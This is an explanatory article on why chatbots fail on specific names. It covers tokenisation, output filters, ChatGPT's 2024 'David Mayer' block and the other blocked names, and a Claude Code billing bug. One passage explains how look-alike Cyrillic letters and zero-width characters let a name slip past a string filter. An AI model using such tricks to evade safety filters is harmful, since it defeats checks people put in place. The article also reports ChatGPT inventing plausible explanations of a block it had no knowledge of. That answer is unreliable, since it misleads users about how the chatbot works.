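# Why a single name can trigger errors in language models: tokenisation, string matching and refusals

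## The parts of a chatbot that a name passes through

Chatbots sometimes fail on one exact name but handle a nearly identical one without trouble. In the best-known case, in late 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT could not output the name "David Mayer". According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), users who asked who David Mayer was saw an answer begin, then disappear and be replaced by "I'm unable to produce a response." Felton (2024) reported in *ChatGPT Won't Say The Name "David Mayer"* that ChatGPT would still repeat "David Meyer" and other variant spellings on request.

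Nothing about the name David Mayer explains the error. Many people have that name, and the two spellings differ by one vowel. The cause must lie somewhere in the chatbot, which has more parts than the chat window suggests. A large language model produces text by repeatedly choosing what comes next. Ordinary software around it assembles the request, checks it, checks the answer and displays the result. Some of these parts work on characters, some on numbers that stand for pieces of text, and some on patterns the model learned in training, and a name can cause an error in any of these forms.

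The order and number of steps vary between products, and companies publish few details, but developer documentation from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI describes the same basic outline.

### Before the model

Suppose a user types "Write a short biography of David Mayer." The app, which is the web page or phone program, receives this prompt as characters. A computer stores each character as a numeric code; for example, capital M is 77 and small a is 97. The app then sends the prompt to the company's servers, usually with the earlier messages, because the model keeps no memory between answers. A name typed once therefore goes through the system again at every later turn. This explains why Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says that once a safety check has stopped an answer, the programmer must remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, or clear the history, because otherwise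 the stops will continue.

A name can reach a chatbot through an image as well as through typed text. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) describes how the prompt engineer Riley Goodside hid "David Mayer" in faint type inside a picture of an equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture.

Input checks come next. The simplest is string matching, which searches text for a given sequence of characters without regard to its meaning. The sequences usually come from a blocklist, a list of strings that a filter acts on. Microsoft lets customers of its cloud service write their own blocklists, with up to 10,000 terms per list, and every entry is either an exact string or a pattern that covers several strings. Before comparing strings, a filter may apply normalisation, which removes differences in case, accents, spacing or character codes so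 that, for example, "DAVID MAYER" and "David Mayer" match.

A classifier is a trained model that scores text for a category, such as harmful content. It doesn't use a list of forbidden strings, though a name can still change its score. The company or its customer decides what score is too high. In one example in Google's *Safety and content filters*, a blocked answer scores about 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the probability that it is dangerous content, and about 0.43 for severity. Microsoft runs both the prompt and the answer through a set of classifiers.

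Whatever the method, an input check lets the prompt through or stops it. When a blocklist stops a prompt on Microsoft's service, the programmer gets an error with the code 400 and the identifier of the list responsible. (In Microsoft's example the list is "pizza".)

If the prompt passes, software adds a system prompt before it, containing the product's instructions and context. The system prompt in Google's sample code is "Be as mean as possible", presumably to trigger the filters. The software also labels each part of the combined text by its source. OpenAI's *Chat*, the reference page for its programming interface, lists five such labels: developer, system, user, assistant and tool. All of this is still text, so a name in the system prompt reaches the model just as a name in the user's message does.

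The tokeniser is the program that cuts text into tokens before it reaches the model and joins tokens back into text afterwards. A token is a piece of text (a word, part of a word or a single byte) that the model takes in and produces as one unit. Developers usually build a tokeniser by byte-pair encoding, which starts from small pieces and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. As a result, common words tend to become single tokens while rare ones stay in fragments. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model receives these numbers instead of the characters. One tokeniser might split "David Mayer" into three tokens, "David", " May" and "er", while another company's might split it into two or four.

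### Inside the model

The model first uses each token's number to look up its embedding, the list of numbers by which the model represents that token. Token numbers are only labels, so tokens 5,000 and 5,001 are no more alike than any other two. Embeddings carry information because training adjusts them until tokens that occur in similar surroundings have similar lists. An under-trained token, also called a glitch token, is a token in the vocabulary that the model saw rarely or never in training. With so few examples to adjust it, its embedding may have little to do with the text the token stands for.

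The embeddings then pass through many layers of arithmetic, which combine each token's numbers with those of the tokens before it. The numbers that come out of later layers carry information about the passage as a whole. Researchers call the patterns in these numbers features, and the model develops them during training rather than following rules written by programmers. One feature might respond to surnames, another to people whom the training text often mentions, and another to requests for private information.

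At the end, the model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *s*, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(*i*) = e^(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*s*ⱼ)

Software selects one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next. A chatbot writes a biography of David Mayer this way, and his name appears only if the software selects each token that spells it. OpenAI lets programmers see the log probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. These are natural logarithms, so a value of −0.69 means that the token had a probability of about 50%.

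The scores come from two stages of training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then tune it on examples and ratings of preferred answers, including refusals of requests it should decline. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved from training centred on refusals to what it calls safe completions, which aim to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. It reports gains in both safety and helpfulness.

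### Between the model and the screen

The tokeniser turns the chosen tokens back into characters, and the text then goes through the output filter, software that checks it before or while the user sees it and can stop it. The filter can use string matching, classifiers or both. It can let the text through unchanged, cut it short or block it entirely.

An output filter can block an answer that the model wrote without difficulty. Google describes its filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour. When a filter blocks an answer, it empties the field that held the text and gives the model no feedback. In Microsoft's documented example of an answer that hit a blocklist, the message contains no text, but the usage count still records 75 tokens of output because the model had generated the answer before the filter removed it.

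A chatbot is therefore an unreliable source of information about its own filters. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) asked ChatGPT, after the fault had gone, why it had been unable to produce the name. ChatGPT replied, "I'm not sure what happened there!" and added that it could normally mention any name. If OpenAI's filter works as Google's does, the model had no information about the stop and was producing a plausible sentence.

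What users see also depends on when a filter checks the text. Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing text while the model is still producing it. A filter can hold back each stretch of text until it has checked it, or it can check in parallel and intervene late. *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes Microsoft's documentation on both arrangements. One programmer there had been getting slow, halting answers, switched to the parallel kind and found that text arrived almost at once. With parallel checking, though, users may see words that the filter then rejects. The vanishing answers about David Mayer are consistent with a late check like this, though OpenAI has not published how its own filter worked.

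Some checks at this end don't work on characters. For GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, OpenAI added "activation classifiers" to detect cyber abuse. These score learned features in the model's activations, the numbers inside its layers, so they don't depend on particular wording.

In the last step, display, the app receives text and signals about how the answer ended. It shows the text, removes what it has already shown, or prints its own message.

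### What one letter changes

"David Mayer" and "David Meyer" each have eleven characters, counting the space, and differ only in the eighth. An exact search for the blocked string "David Mayer" compares the character codes at that position, 97 for "a" and 101 for "e", and reports no match because they are unequal. The search doesn't count partial matches, so it treats "David Meyer" the same as an unrelated name. Only normalisation or a broader pattern could make both spellings match, and normalising case and accents would not be enough for this pair.

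Changing one letter in a name can alter the sequence of tokens the tokeniser produces. The change may swap one token for another, or move the boundaries between tokens so that a surname that was one token becomes two or three. How much changes depends on which strings were frequent in the text developers used to build the vocabulary. The model can therefore receive quite different tokens for a rare spelling of a common name than for the usual spelling.

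Changing one letter in a name can have a small or large effect on a trained model, depending on how the training text used each spelling. The misspelling "Shakespere" turns up often enough in training text for a model to treat it much like "Shakespeare", even if the tokens differ. "Manet" and "Monet" also differ by one letter, but they are different painters, and a good model should give a different biography for each. If a model has learned to decline questions about one person, changing a letter in that person's name may remove the refusal or make no difference.

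Testers can isolate a name's effect by comparing two prompts that differ only in the spelling or identity of that name, as Felton did with Mayer and Meyer. Exact string matching would produce a sharp difference between two spellings, but so could an odd token or a learned reaction to one famous person.

### Refusals and software stops

A refusal is an answer in which the model declines the request. The model generates it token by token, like any other answer. An over-refusal is a refusal of a harmless request, such as declining to alphabetise a class list because one pupil shares a name with somebody notorious. When a filter stops an answer, however, the model has not refused, and the user sees a message that a programmer wrote in advance.

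On screen, a refusal by the model can be hard to tell apart from a message produced by other software in the chatbot. "I'm unable to produce a response" is in the first person, so it sounds like a chatbot declining a request. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* found the same sentence for three different names, along with "There was an error generating a response", after which the chat ended. The identical wording and the ended chat suggest that the messages came from other software. Other notices are less ambiguous. For example, OpenAI lists "This content can’t be shown" among the messages that users may see when a request triggers additional safety checks.

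Programmers have better evidence than wording, because the companies' interfaces report why an answer ended:

| Company | The model writes a refusal | A filter stops the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ordinary text | Stop reason "refusal" |
| Google | Ordinary text, normally with the finish reason "STOP" | "SAFETY" for harmful content, "BLOCKLIST" for a listed term |
| OpenAI | Text in a separate "refusal" field | Finish reason "content_filter" |

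Anthropic's stop reason "refusal" is easy to misread. It means that a classifier intervened, while a refusal that the model wrote arrives as normal text without that stop reason. Google's codes are the most useful for questions about names because they distinguish a match on a list from a classifier's judgement.

A software stop does not always technically count as an error. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* reserves "error" for a failure to process the request and treats a stop reason as part of every successful response. A classifier's stop therefore returns the code 200, which means success, and a programmer who monitors only error rates will miss it. Microsoft's blocklists return a 400 error when a listed term appears in the prompt, but a 200 and a cut-off text when it appears in the answer.

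### The app and the API

Most people use a language model through a consumer app such as ChatGPT. Programmers can also bypass the app and reach a model through an interface called an API. They then supply their own system prompt and display, and the filters may differ from those in the app.

Ars Technica found in 2024 that the names that stopped ChatGPT had no effect on answers through OpenAI's API or in the Playground, a site where developers test models. Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, likewise placed the problem only in the consumer apps. This difference was the best clue outsiders had, and it showed that OpenAI's models could write the names. It did not quite prove that a filter was responsible, because an app may run a differently tuned version of a model and adds its own system prompt. But OpenAI then said that one of its tools had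 mistakenly flagged "David Mayer" and kept the name out of responses.

Companies also run filters on models accessed through an API. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes classifiers that sort API requests to GPT-5 by risk. If a request fails a check that runs before streaming begins, OpenAI returns no tokens. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* covers ChatGPT, the API and the coding tool Codex. Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, but customers cannot adjust its filters for child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information. Testing a model without a company's filters requires downloading its weights, the numbers that training produced, and running it on one's own machine. OpenAI has never released the weights of the models behind ChatGPT in 2024, so outsiders had to use the app and the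 API to investigate the names that stopped it.

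## The names that stopped ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024

The earliest reports concern the name "Brian Hood". In spring 2023, a reader left several comments on the technology blog Techdirt about ChatGPT breaking on the name. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, published a year and a half later, dates the comments to about a month after Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI over false statements ChatGPT had generated about him. Ars Technica encountered the same error in mid-2023 while writing about the dispute, according to a summary of its later article in eDiscovery Today's *Names That Break ChatGPT Can Cause Other Problems* (2024). Neither sighting drew much attention, and Techdirt's writer meant to cover the error but didn't.

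Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who studies internet governance, also knew about the fault before most of the press. Felton reported that Zittrain wrote on X that ChatGPT had treated his name this way "for a while".

The fault became famous through a much more common name, "David Mayer". A Reddit user posted about it on 26 November 2024, and the story spread to other sites over the following weekend. AI Incident Database's *Incident 855*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms from AI systems, gives the date as 30 November, and 404 Media also placed the discovery at the weekend. Both dates probably mark when the story began to spread widely.

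People first wanted to know who David Mayer was. 404 Media counted five threads about him on a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories, where many users settled on David Mayer de Rothschild, an environmentalist and heir to the banking family. Others proposed a theatre historian of the same name, who had died in 2023, or a Chechen militant who had used the name as an alias. (The historian had already suffered from this coincidence, because terrorist watch lists confused him with the militant.)

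People then tried other names. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* credits the AI investor Justine Moore with finding at least six more that stopped ChatGPT, but the lists news sites printed contain only five besides David Mayer: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The count of six may have included Mayer.

The error for "David Mayer" disappeared within about a week of the Reddit post. Techdirt found it gone on Monday 2 December. Cuthbertson's *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (2024), which The Independent published at 02:51 GMT on Tuesday, still described the error as current. By 11:32 that morning, Cuthbertson's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* (2024) reported that ChatGPT could write the name. OpenAI therefore seems to have lifted the block late on Monday, American time. It kept the blocks on the other five names. Shibu's *There Are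 Certain Words That Will Break ChatGPT* (2024), published that Tuesday, still reported errors for Faber, Hood and Turley.

### OpenAI's two statements

OpenAI told The Guardian on 3 December 2024 that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name and prevented it from appearing in responses" (quoted in ZME Science). The company said it was working on a fix.

OpenAI gave the news site TechCrunch a different-sounding explanation on the same day. Mind Matters' *Why does OpenAI’s ChatGPT crash at the name “David Mayer”?* reproduces the TechCrunch report, in which OpenAI confirmed that internal privacy tools had flagged the name and said that ChatGPT sometimes "does not provide certain information about people to protect their privacy". OpenAI declined to give further detail about the tools.

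The two statements are compatible, although one calls the block a mistake and the other sounds like a defence of it. OpenAI apparently uses a tool to keep some information about some people out of ChatGPT's answers, and the tool blocked "David Mayer" by mistake. The other five names may have stayed blocked after OpenAI fixed the sixth because those blocks were intentional, but OpenAI did not say so. It also did not say whether an employee or a program had flagged "David Mayer", or which David Mayer, if any, the tool was supposed to protect.

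In the forum thread *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, one commenter pointed out that OpenAI had admitted to having a tool that hides names but had neither confirmed nor denied that a "right to be forgotten" request was involved. This right, under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets people have certain personal data erased. The commenter took OpenAI's silence as confirmation, but a company that never discusses individual requests would give the same non-answer whether or not there had been one. The statement about privacy is better evidence of a request, though a company can have privacy reasons for hiding a name without having received a formal request.

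OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, a help page from 2026, explains how people can ask the company to stop information about them, including their names, from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. It says that staff assess each request individually. The page shows that OpenAI had a use for a tool like the one it mentioned in 2024, but it does not describe how the information is removed, so it does not show that the tool was a list of names.

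ChatGPT's own explanations did not help identify the cause. While the block was in place, the chatbot said it had no restrictions on specific names unless certain privacy or copyright criteria applied. After the fix, Cuthbertson asked it what had gone wrong, and it suggested "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets", along with a possible problem in its filtering, a list broad enough that some of it was likely to be close to the truth.

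### What users saw

The error ended the chat, so users had to open a new one to continue. Sometimes the error message was the entire reply, as in a screenshot of the question "Who is Jonathan Zittrain?" from the Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard research centre that Zittrain co-founded and directs. In other cases, Zittrain wrote in The Atlantic on 17 December 2024, answers broke off mid-sentence and sometimes mid-word. He compared the effect to the "blue screen of death" that Microsoft Windows shows when it crashes.

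Zittrain found that ChatGPT also failed when the user had not typed his name but the answer to the question was his name. A participant in the forum thread may have seen the same thing with "David Mayer". When he asked about Akhmed Chatayev, the militant who had used that alias, ChatGPT wrote Chatayev's real name repeatedly without an error. When he asked about aliases, it began to answer and then produced an error. This fits Zittrain's account, but it is a single anecdote, and another participant objected that ChatGPT had recently stopped in mid-answer on an unrelated question about a poem.

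Another user changed the name on his ChatGPT account to David Mayer and asked the chatbot to recite his account information. Cuthbertson reports that this also failed, although the request was not about the name and did not include it.

### The evidence for an output filter

Zittrain concluded that the behaviour seemed to be attached to the last step of ChatGPT's output, where an output filter acts. Outsiders could not inspect OpenAI's software, so the argument for such a filter depends on ruling out other explanations.

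The names caused no trouble in the API or the Playground, which counts against a fault in the tokeniser or the model. One participant in the forum thread proposed that "David Mayer" was a glitch token. Others raised three good objections: earlier glitch tokens had not produced this error message, most tokenisers would split a first name and a surname into separate tokens, and "David Mayer" occurs so often on the internet that a shortage of training examples is hard to believe.

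The errors probably did not come from a refusal the model had learned. Replies stopped partway through a word, which a refusal written by the model would not normally do, and the chat closed, which the model could not cause. A learned refusal would also tend to depend on the request, because a model can tell a question about someone's private life from an instruction to repeat a name. But the error came in any context, even in the middle of a conversation on another subject. OpenAI also made one name usable within days and left five others blocked, which is easy to do by deleting an entry from a list and much harder to do by retraining a model.

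A particular string seems to have triggered the errors, rather than a classifier that judged the subject to be harmful or private. Such a classifier should react to what the text says about a person. ChatGPT would talk freely about the Rothschild heir as "David de Rothschild", as both ZME Science and Felton found, yet it failed on the bare words "David Mayer", which could also refer to him. The contrast between "David Mayer" and the near-identical "David Meyer" also suggests string matching.

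The filter seems to have checked ChatGPT's answers, not just the user's messages. In Zittrain's test, his name was the answer to a question that did not contain it, so a filter that checked only the question would have missed it. OpenAI's statement to The Guardian also described a tool that kept a name from appearing in responses.

The restrictions appear to have been specific to ChatGPT. Cuthbertson found no restriction on "David Mayer" in ChatGPT's main competitors or in any major search engine. ZME Science found no similar restrictions in other AI systems, and the image generator Midjourney gave it a picture of Brian Hood when asked. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so a fault in that text would probably have affected other chatbots too. A court order covering the whole industry would also have affected them.

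An output filter that matches strings is the only proposed explanation that accounts for all of these results, though no single observation is conclusive. The API result, for instance, could also mean that the app ran a specially tuned model, and the "David de Rothschild" result is uninformative if the block had nothing to do with him. OpenAI said that a tool had flagged a name and kept it out of responses, which is close to a description of such a filter.

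It is unclear whether ChatGPT also checked the user's message. 404 Media got the error by typing a name anywhere in a prompt, so software may have searched the prompt, or the output filter may have caught the name when ChatGPT tried to repeat it in its answer, as chatbots usually do. It is also unclear whether the filter used a plain list. That is the simplest explanation, because exact spelling mattered and context did not, but OpenAI has not published the code or any list of names.

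The AI Incident Database describes hard-coded filters that block prompts, but then calls the errors "likely related to post-training interventions". Post-training usually means the second stage of training, in which developers tune the model itself. The API result makes it unlikely that such tuning caused the errors.

### Did anyone know why?

Ars Technica claimed in a headline that "we know why" certain names stopped ChatGPT. Benj Edwards, who wrote the article, attributed the problem to a hard-coded filter, meaning that programmers had written the names into the software. Techdirt objected that Edwards "falsely claims" to know the reason and that his reporting contained much the same speculation as everyone else's.

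Edwards replied in the comments under the Techdirt article that the names stopped ChatGPT because OpenAI had added them to a hard-coded filter. He said the filter dated from April 2023, after a settlement with Hood, and was meant to prevent ChatGPT from making up false information about people. He added that OpenAI reads all his articles and had not disputed his reporting.

Edwards and Techdirt were largely answering different questions. Edwards gives a good explanation of the mechanism that makes ChatGPT stop at a name. Techdirt does not really dispute it. Its subheading refers to "hard-coding blocks", and its article says that OpenAI appears to have hard-coded ChatGPT to break on certain names. But Techdirt is right that the reporting on why OpenAI chose these names and not others was mostly inference.

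Edwards's reply goes further than his evidence in two places. April 2023 is a reasonable date for the start of the filter, because it falls between Hood's threat and the first reports of the error. But eDiscovery Today, summarising the Ars Technica article, says only that the first filter "possibly" appeared then, and that the reason for filtering some of the names is unclear. OpenAI's failure to dispute the article is also weak support for it, particularly because the company has said so little. When OpenAI did comment, it described a privacy tool and did not mention defamation.

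Techdirt also claims a motive in its subheading, which says that OpenAI hard-coded the blocks "to avoid nuisance threats". The article supports this well for Hood but poorly for several of the other names.

### Why these six names?

Reporters and Reddit users tried to work out a reason for each name from what was publicly known about its best-known bearer.

| Name | Probable person | Reason that outsiders suggested | What bears on it |
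|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threat to sue for defamation | The first reports came about a month after the threat |
| Jonathan Turley | Law professor at George Washington University | Complaint that ChatGPT had defamed him | He never sued, and says OpenAI never contacted him |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Law professor at Harvard | GDPR request, or his writing on AI | He denies making a request |
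| David Faber | Reporter at the business channel CNBC | GDPR request | No public evidence |
| Guido Scorza | Board member of Italy's data protection authority | GDPR request | He posted about such a request in 2023 |
| David Mayer | Unknown | GDPR request by one of several men | OpenAI calls the block a mistake |

The evidence is strongest for Hood, because the timing fits and his dispute was with OpenAI. It is next strongest for Scorza, because he had written publicly about using the GDPR to remove his data from ChatGPT. There is a plausible motive for blocking Turley's name, but no direct evidence that anyone decided to do so. He told 404 Media that he did not know why the error occurred.

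The suggestions for the remaining three names are close to guesswork. Zittrain said that he had not asked to be forgotten. Some Reddit users had assumed that he had because he has written about the right to be forgotten, which he has called a "bad solution to a real problem". David Mayer de Rothschild told The Guardian that he had not asked for his name to be removed and had never had any contact with ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have had any specific information about Faber.

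OpenAI may have added names to the list at different times and for different reasons, rather than by a single rule. A rule based on lawsuits does not fit the list. Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023 over false claims that ChatGPT had made about him, but his name caused no error, while Turley's did although he had not sued. Another theory was based on The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which cites work by both Turley and Zittrain. However, when 404 Media entered the names of other writers whose work is cited in the suit, ChatGPT handled them normally. A rule based on GDPR requests would have to account for Zittrain, who denies having made one.

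The list contains only the names that people happened to find, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many others the filter held. Searchers had good reason to try people known for disputes with OpenAI or for work on privacy, but no reason to try an unknown private citizen whose request OpenAI had quietly granted. The apparent pattern of lawyers, professors and public figures may therefore partly reflect which names people tried.

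The name alone does not establish which person is meant. "Guido Scorza" and "Jonathan Zittrain" are rare enough that the obvious candidate is very probably the right one. "David Faber" and "Brian Hood" are too common for that inference, and the only reason to link Faber's name to the CNBC reporter is that he is the most famous man who has it.

### After December 2024

Turley's name continued to cause errors after the news coverage died down. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, published on 16 December, Turley (2024) complained that people could disappear from such a system "with little recourse or response" because it had made a mistake about them. He described the block as OpenAI's default response to errors that might prove expensive.

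The latest dated test comes from MRC Free Speech America (2025), an American advocacy group that campaigns against what it regards as censorship by technology companies. In April 2025 its researchers asked ChatGPT about Turley and received "I'm unable to produce a response". They then asked several times whether ChatGPT was not allowed to talk about him, and got the same sentence each time. The group had an interest in the result, but the test was simple, and the message matches the one that other testers had reported four months earlier.

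That result covers one of the five names that OpenAI had left blocked in December 2024. No reliable public test from 2026 has been found for any of the five, so it is unclear whether they are still blocked. New versions of ChatGPT's underlying model may not have removed the blocks, because a filter outside the model can stay in place when OpenAI replaces the model.

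## How string matching finds a name, and why a near spelling passes

A filter like the one that probably stopped ChatGPT at six names can be a very small program. Programmers wrote such filters for email and web forums long before chatbots existed, so the method is well understood even where a company keeps its own version private. A typical filter works in four steps:

1. It normalises the text and the list, for example by turning every letter into lower case.
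2. It searches the text for each listed string.
3. Where it finds one, it checks the characters on either side, so that "David Mayer" doesn't match inside "David Mayerson".
4. It acts on the match, for example by cutting the answer off.

The simplest way to search is to line the listed string up with the start of the text, compare the two character by character, and move along one place at the first difference. An answer of 2,000 characters has 1,990 places where the eleven characters of "David Mayer" could begin, and most of them fail at the first letter. With a list of 10,000 strings of that length, every answer would have nearly 20 million places to check. That is manageable for one answer but wastes computing time across millions of chats.

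Large filters can avoid this with the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published in 1975. It merges all the listed strings into one tree, in which strings with the same beginning share a branch, and then reads the text once. When the next character doesn't continue the current branch, the algorithm follows a link to the longest other beginning that matches the text just read. Suppose the list contains "Anna Marie Stone" and "Marie Curie", and the text is "Anna Marie Curie". After "Anna Marie ", the letter C rules out "Anna Marie Stone", so the algorithm follows the link to "Marie " in the other branch, where C is the next letter. It then finds "Marie Curie" without rereading any text. The running time depends mainly on the length of the text and hardly at all on the length of the list.

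The check on neighbouring characters usually treats letters and digits as parts of a word and everything else as a boundary. "David Mayer's" still matches, because the apostrophe after the r counts as a boundary. The check is of little use in Chinese or Japanese, which don't put spaces between words.

### Which spellings match

Most of the differences between filters come from the first step. Suppose a company lists the invented name "Renée Hart-Lowell". The table shows what four filters would do with it, from strictest on the left to loosest on the right.

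| Text | Exact search | Ignores case and accents | Also ignores hyphens and allows one extra word | Also converts look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renée Hart-Lowell | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| RENÉE HART-LOWELL | No | Match | Match | Match |
| Renee Hart-Lowell | No | Match | Match | Match |
| Renée Hart Lowell | No | No | Match | Match |
| Renée M. Hart-Lowell | No | No | Match | Match |
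| Renée met Hart-Lowell | No | No | Match | Match |
| Renée Hart-Lowell, with a Cyrillic "a" in "Hart" | No | No | No | Match |
| Renée Hart-Lovell | No | No | No | No |

Even the first row can go wrong, because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a numeric code, allows two ways of storing é. It can be one character (code 233) or a plain e (code 101) followed by a separate accent (code 769). The two look the same on screen, but an exact search treats them as different text. A careful programmer uses one of Unicode's standard conversions to bring both to the same form before comparing text.

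To ignore accents, software usually splits each accented letter into a base letter and an accent, then deletes the accent. This turns é into e but doesn't change the Polish ł or the Danish ø, because Unicode doesn't define either as a letter with an accent added. It also turns "Müller" into "Muller", but many Germans without an ü on their keyboard would write "Mueller". To catch all three spellings, a filter needs a special rule for German or a second entry, "Mueller", on its list.

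A filter that allows an extra word between the first name and surname catches middle names and initials, but it also matches "Renée met Hart-Lowell", which is about two people. Spacing and formatting can make a filter miss a name. Chatbots often mark bold text with asterisks, so if only the first name is bold, two asterisks come between it and the surname, and a search of the raw text for the two names separated by a single space will fail.

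Look-alike letters matter mainly when somebody is trying to get past the filter. The Cyrillic "а" (code 1072) and the Latin "a" (code 97) look identical in most fonts. The Unicode Consortium publishes a table of such pairs, which a filter can use to convert a copy of the text before searching it. Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, also break up a name without changing how it looks, and the filter has to delete these separately.

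"Renée Hart-Lovell" passes every filter in the table. The other rows, except the one about two people, show different ways of writing one name, but "Lovell" and "Lowell" are different names, like "Mayer" and "Meyer". A filter catches a near spelling only if someone lists that spelling or the filter accepts approximate matches.

A common measure for approximate matching is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. "Mayer" and "Meyer" are at distance one. But if the alphabet is 26 letters and the space, 610 other strings lie within one edit of "david mayer". Nearly all of them are nonsense, but some are plausible names, including David Meyer, David Maier, David Mayes and Davis Mayer. Matching by sound also catches other people's names. Soundex, a code that Robert Russell patented in 1918 for indexing surnames,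 gives "Mayer", "Meyer", "Moore" and "Murray" the same value, M600. A company that wants to block one person therefore has good reason to let near spellings through.

### Text that arrives in pieces

A chatbot's answer reaches an output filter one or a few tokens at a time, and a listed name usually takes up several tokens. OpenAI has not published its code, so this example is a reconstruction of how such a filter could work. Suppose the model has written "The historian" and then produces " David", " May" and "er".

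None of these pieces contains "David Mayer", so a filter that searched each piece separately would never find the name. The filter must keep the recent text and search it again, or continue the search, whenever a piece arrives. It may also delay showing that text to the user, which requires a buffer, a small store for text received but not yet released.

| Piece that arrives | Possible start of the listed name | On screen without a buffer | On screen with a buffer |
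|---|---|---|---|
| " David" | "David" | The historian David | The historian |
| " May" | "David May" | The historian David May | The historian |
| "er" | "David Mayer" (complete) | The historian David May, then an error | The historian, then an error |

The match is complete only at the third piece, and without a buffer most of the name is already on the screen by then. A buffering filter holds back the longest stretch at the end of the text that could be the start of a listed string. In the Aho–Corasick algorithm, the current position in the tree represents this stretch, so the filter needs no extra computation to find it.

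If the model had written " Mey" instead of " May", the held text would have become "David Mey", which cannot lead to a match. The filter would have released all of it at once, and the user would have noticed nothing.

For "David Mayer" alone, the buffer never needs to hold more than ten characters, one fewer than the name has. Checking for whole words adds one more, because after "Mayer" the filter has to wait for the next character in case the model is writing "Mayerson". At 50 tokens a second, waiting for two extra tokens takes only 0.04 seconds. A rule that allows middle names needs a longer buffer, since a long middle name may come between "David" and "Mayer".

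Zittrain reported that some answers broke off mid-word, which fits a filter that checked each piece of text and showed it without waiting for the next. The answers that vanished suggest a check after the text was shown. ChatGPT may have done both, depending on how far the check lagged behind the model's output.

### Namesakes

A filter can match a string perfectly and still stop the wrong person. The usual measure of this is precision, which for a listed name is:

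precision = mentions of the intended person ÷ all mentions of the string

The same filter, with the same settings, can be much more precise for a rare name than for a common one, as two invented cases show. A man with a common name complains about a chatbot, and the company adds his name to the filter's list. In the following month, 1,000 answers contain the name, but only 40 are about him. The filter's precision is 4%, and it has stopped 960 answers about other people. A woman with a rare name makes the same complaint. Her name appears in 50 answers, of which 48 are about her, so the precision is 96% and the filter has stopped two answers by mistake.

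Precision doesn't account for the mentions that the filter misses. If the filter catches 48 mentions of the woman but misses 32 that refer to her by her surname, her job or a misspelling, it has caught 60% of the 80 mentions. This share is its recall. Loosening the match usually raises recall and lowers precision. If the company lists the man's surname alone, the filter might catch 60 mentions of him instead of 40, but they would be among 5,000 mentions of the surname, so precision would fall to 1.2%.

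An average also doesn't show which users the errors affect. Ars Technica guessed that hundreds if not thousands of people share the name David Mayer. Most users would never notice a block on the name, but a David Mayer who wants help with his own CV or email signature would run into it constantly, and the filter's precision in his chats is close to zero.

Programmers call this kind of mistake the Scunthorpe problem. In 1996 the internet provider AOL stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscene word. Checking for whole words would have prevented that error, but it doesn't help when the matched word is itself a name. In 2008 a news site run by the American Family Association, a conservative Christian group, automatically replaced "gay" with "homosexual" in agency reports, so a story about the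 sprinter Tyson Gay called him "Tyson Homosexual". The software had matched a complete, correctly spelt word, though the capital letter might have warned a human editor that it was a name.

### The commit message that changed a bill

A string match can have effects other than stopping an answer. In April 2026, one changed how Anthropic billed customers of Claude Code, its programming tool.

Claude Code runs on the user's computer and sends requests to Anthropic's models. Subscribers get a usage allowance and can pay for "extra usage" beyond it. On 25 April the user sasha-id filed issue 53262 in Claude Code's public bug tracker on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Claude Code had used $200.98 of extra usage, although the account's dashboard showed 86% of the weekly allowance left.

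The cause was a file name in a commit message. Git, a program that records a project's history, stores such a message with each saved change. Sasha-id found the responsible message by binary search: testing half of the candidates, keeping the half that shows the fault, and repeating. Searching 1,000 messages this way takes about ten tests. *When Your Coding Agent's String-Matcher Becomes a Billing Decision*, by the blogger Arthur, gives the resulting reproduction, which runs in fifteen seconds. The steps are to create an empty project, save one small file with the message "add HERMES.md", and ask Claude Code to say hello. On an account with no extra usage left, the request fails with the error "You're out of extra usage". On an account with credit, it presumably succeeds and costs money.

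The reported variants narrow down the rule:

| In the test project | Result |
|---|---|
| Commit message "add HERMES.md" | Billed as extra usage |
| Commit message "add hermes.md" | Normal |
| Commit message "add HERMES.txt" | Normal |
| Commit message "add AGENTS.md" | Normal |
| A file called HERMES.md, not named in the commit message | Normal |

The software treated "HERMES.md" and "hermes.md" differently, which suggests that it searched for a literal string and did not normalise case. A model judging what the request was about would have had little reason to do so. The last row indicates that the software read the commit message, and that having the file in the project was not enough.

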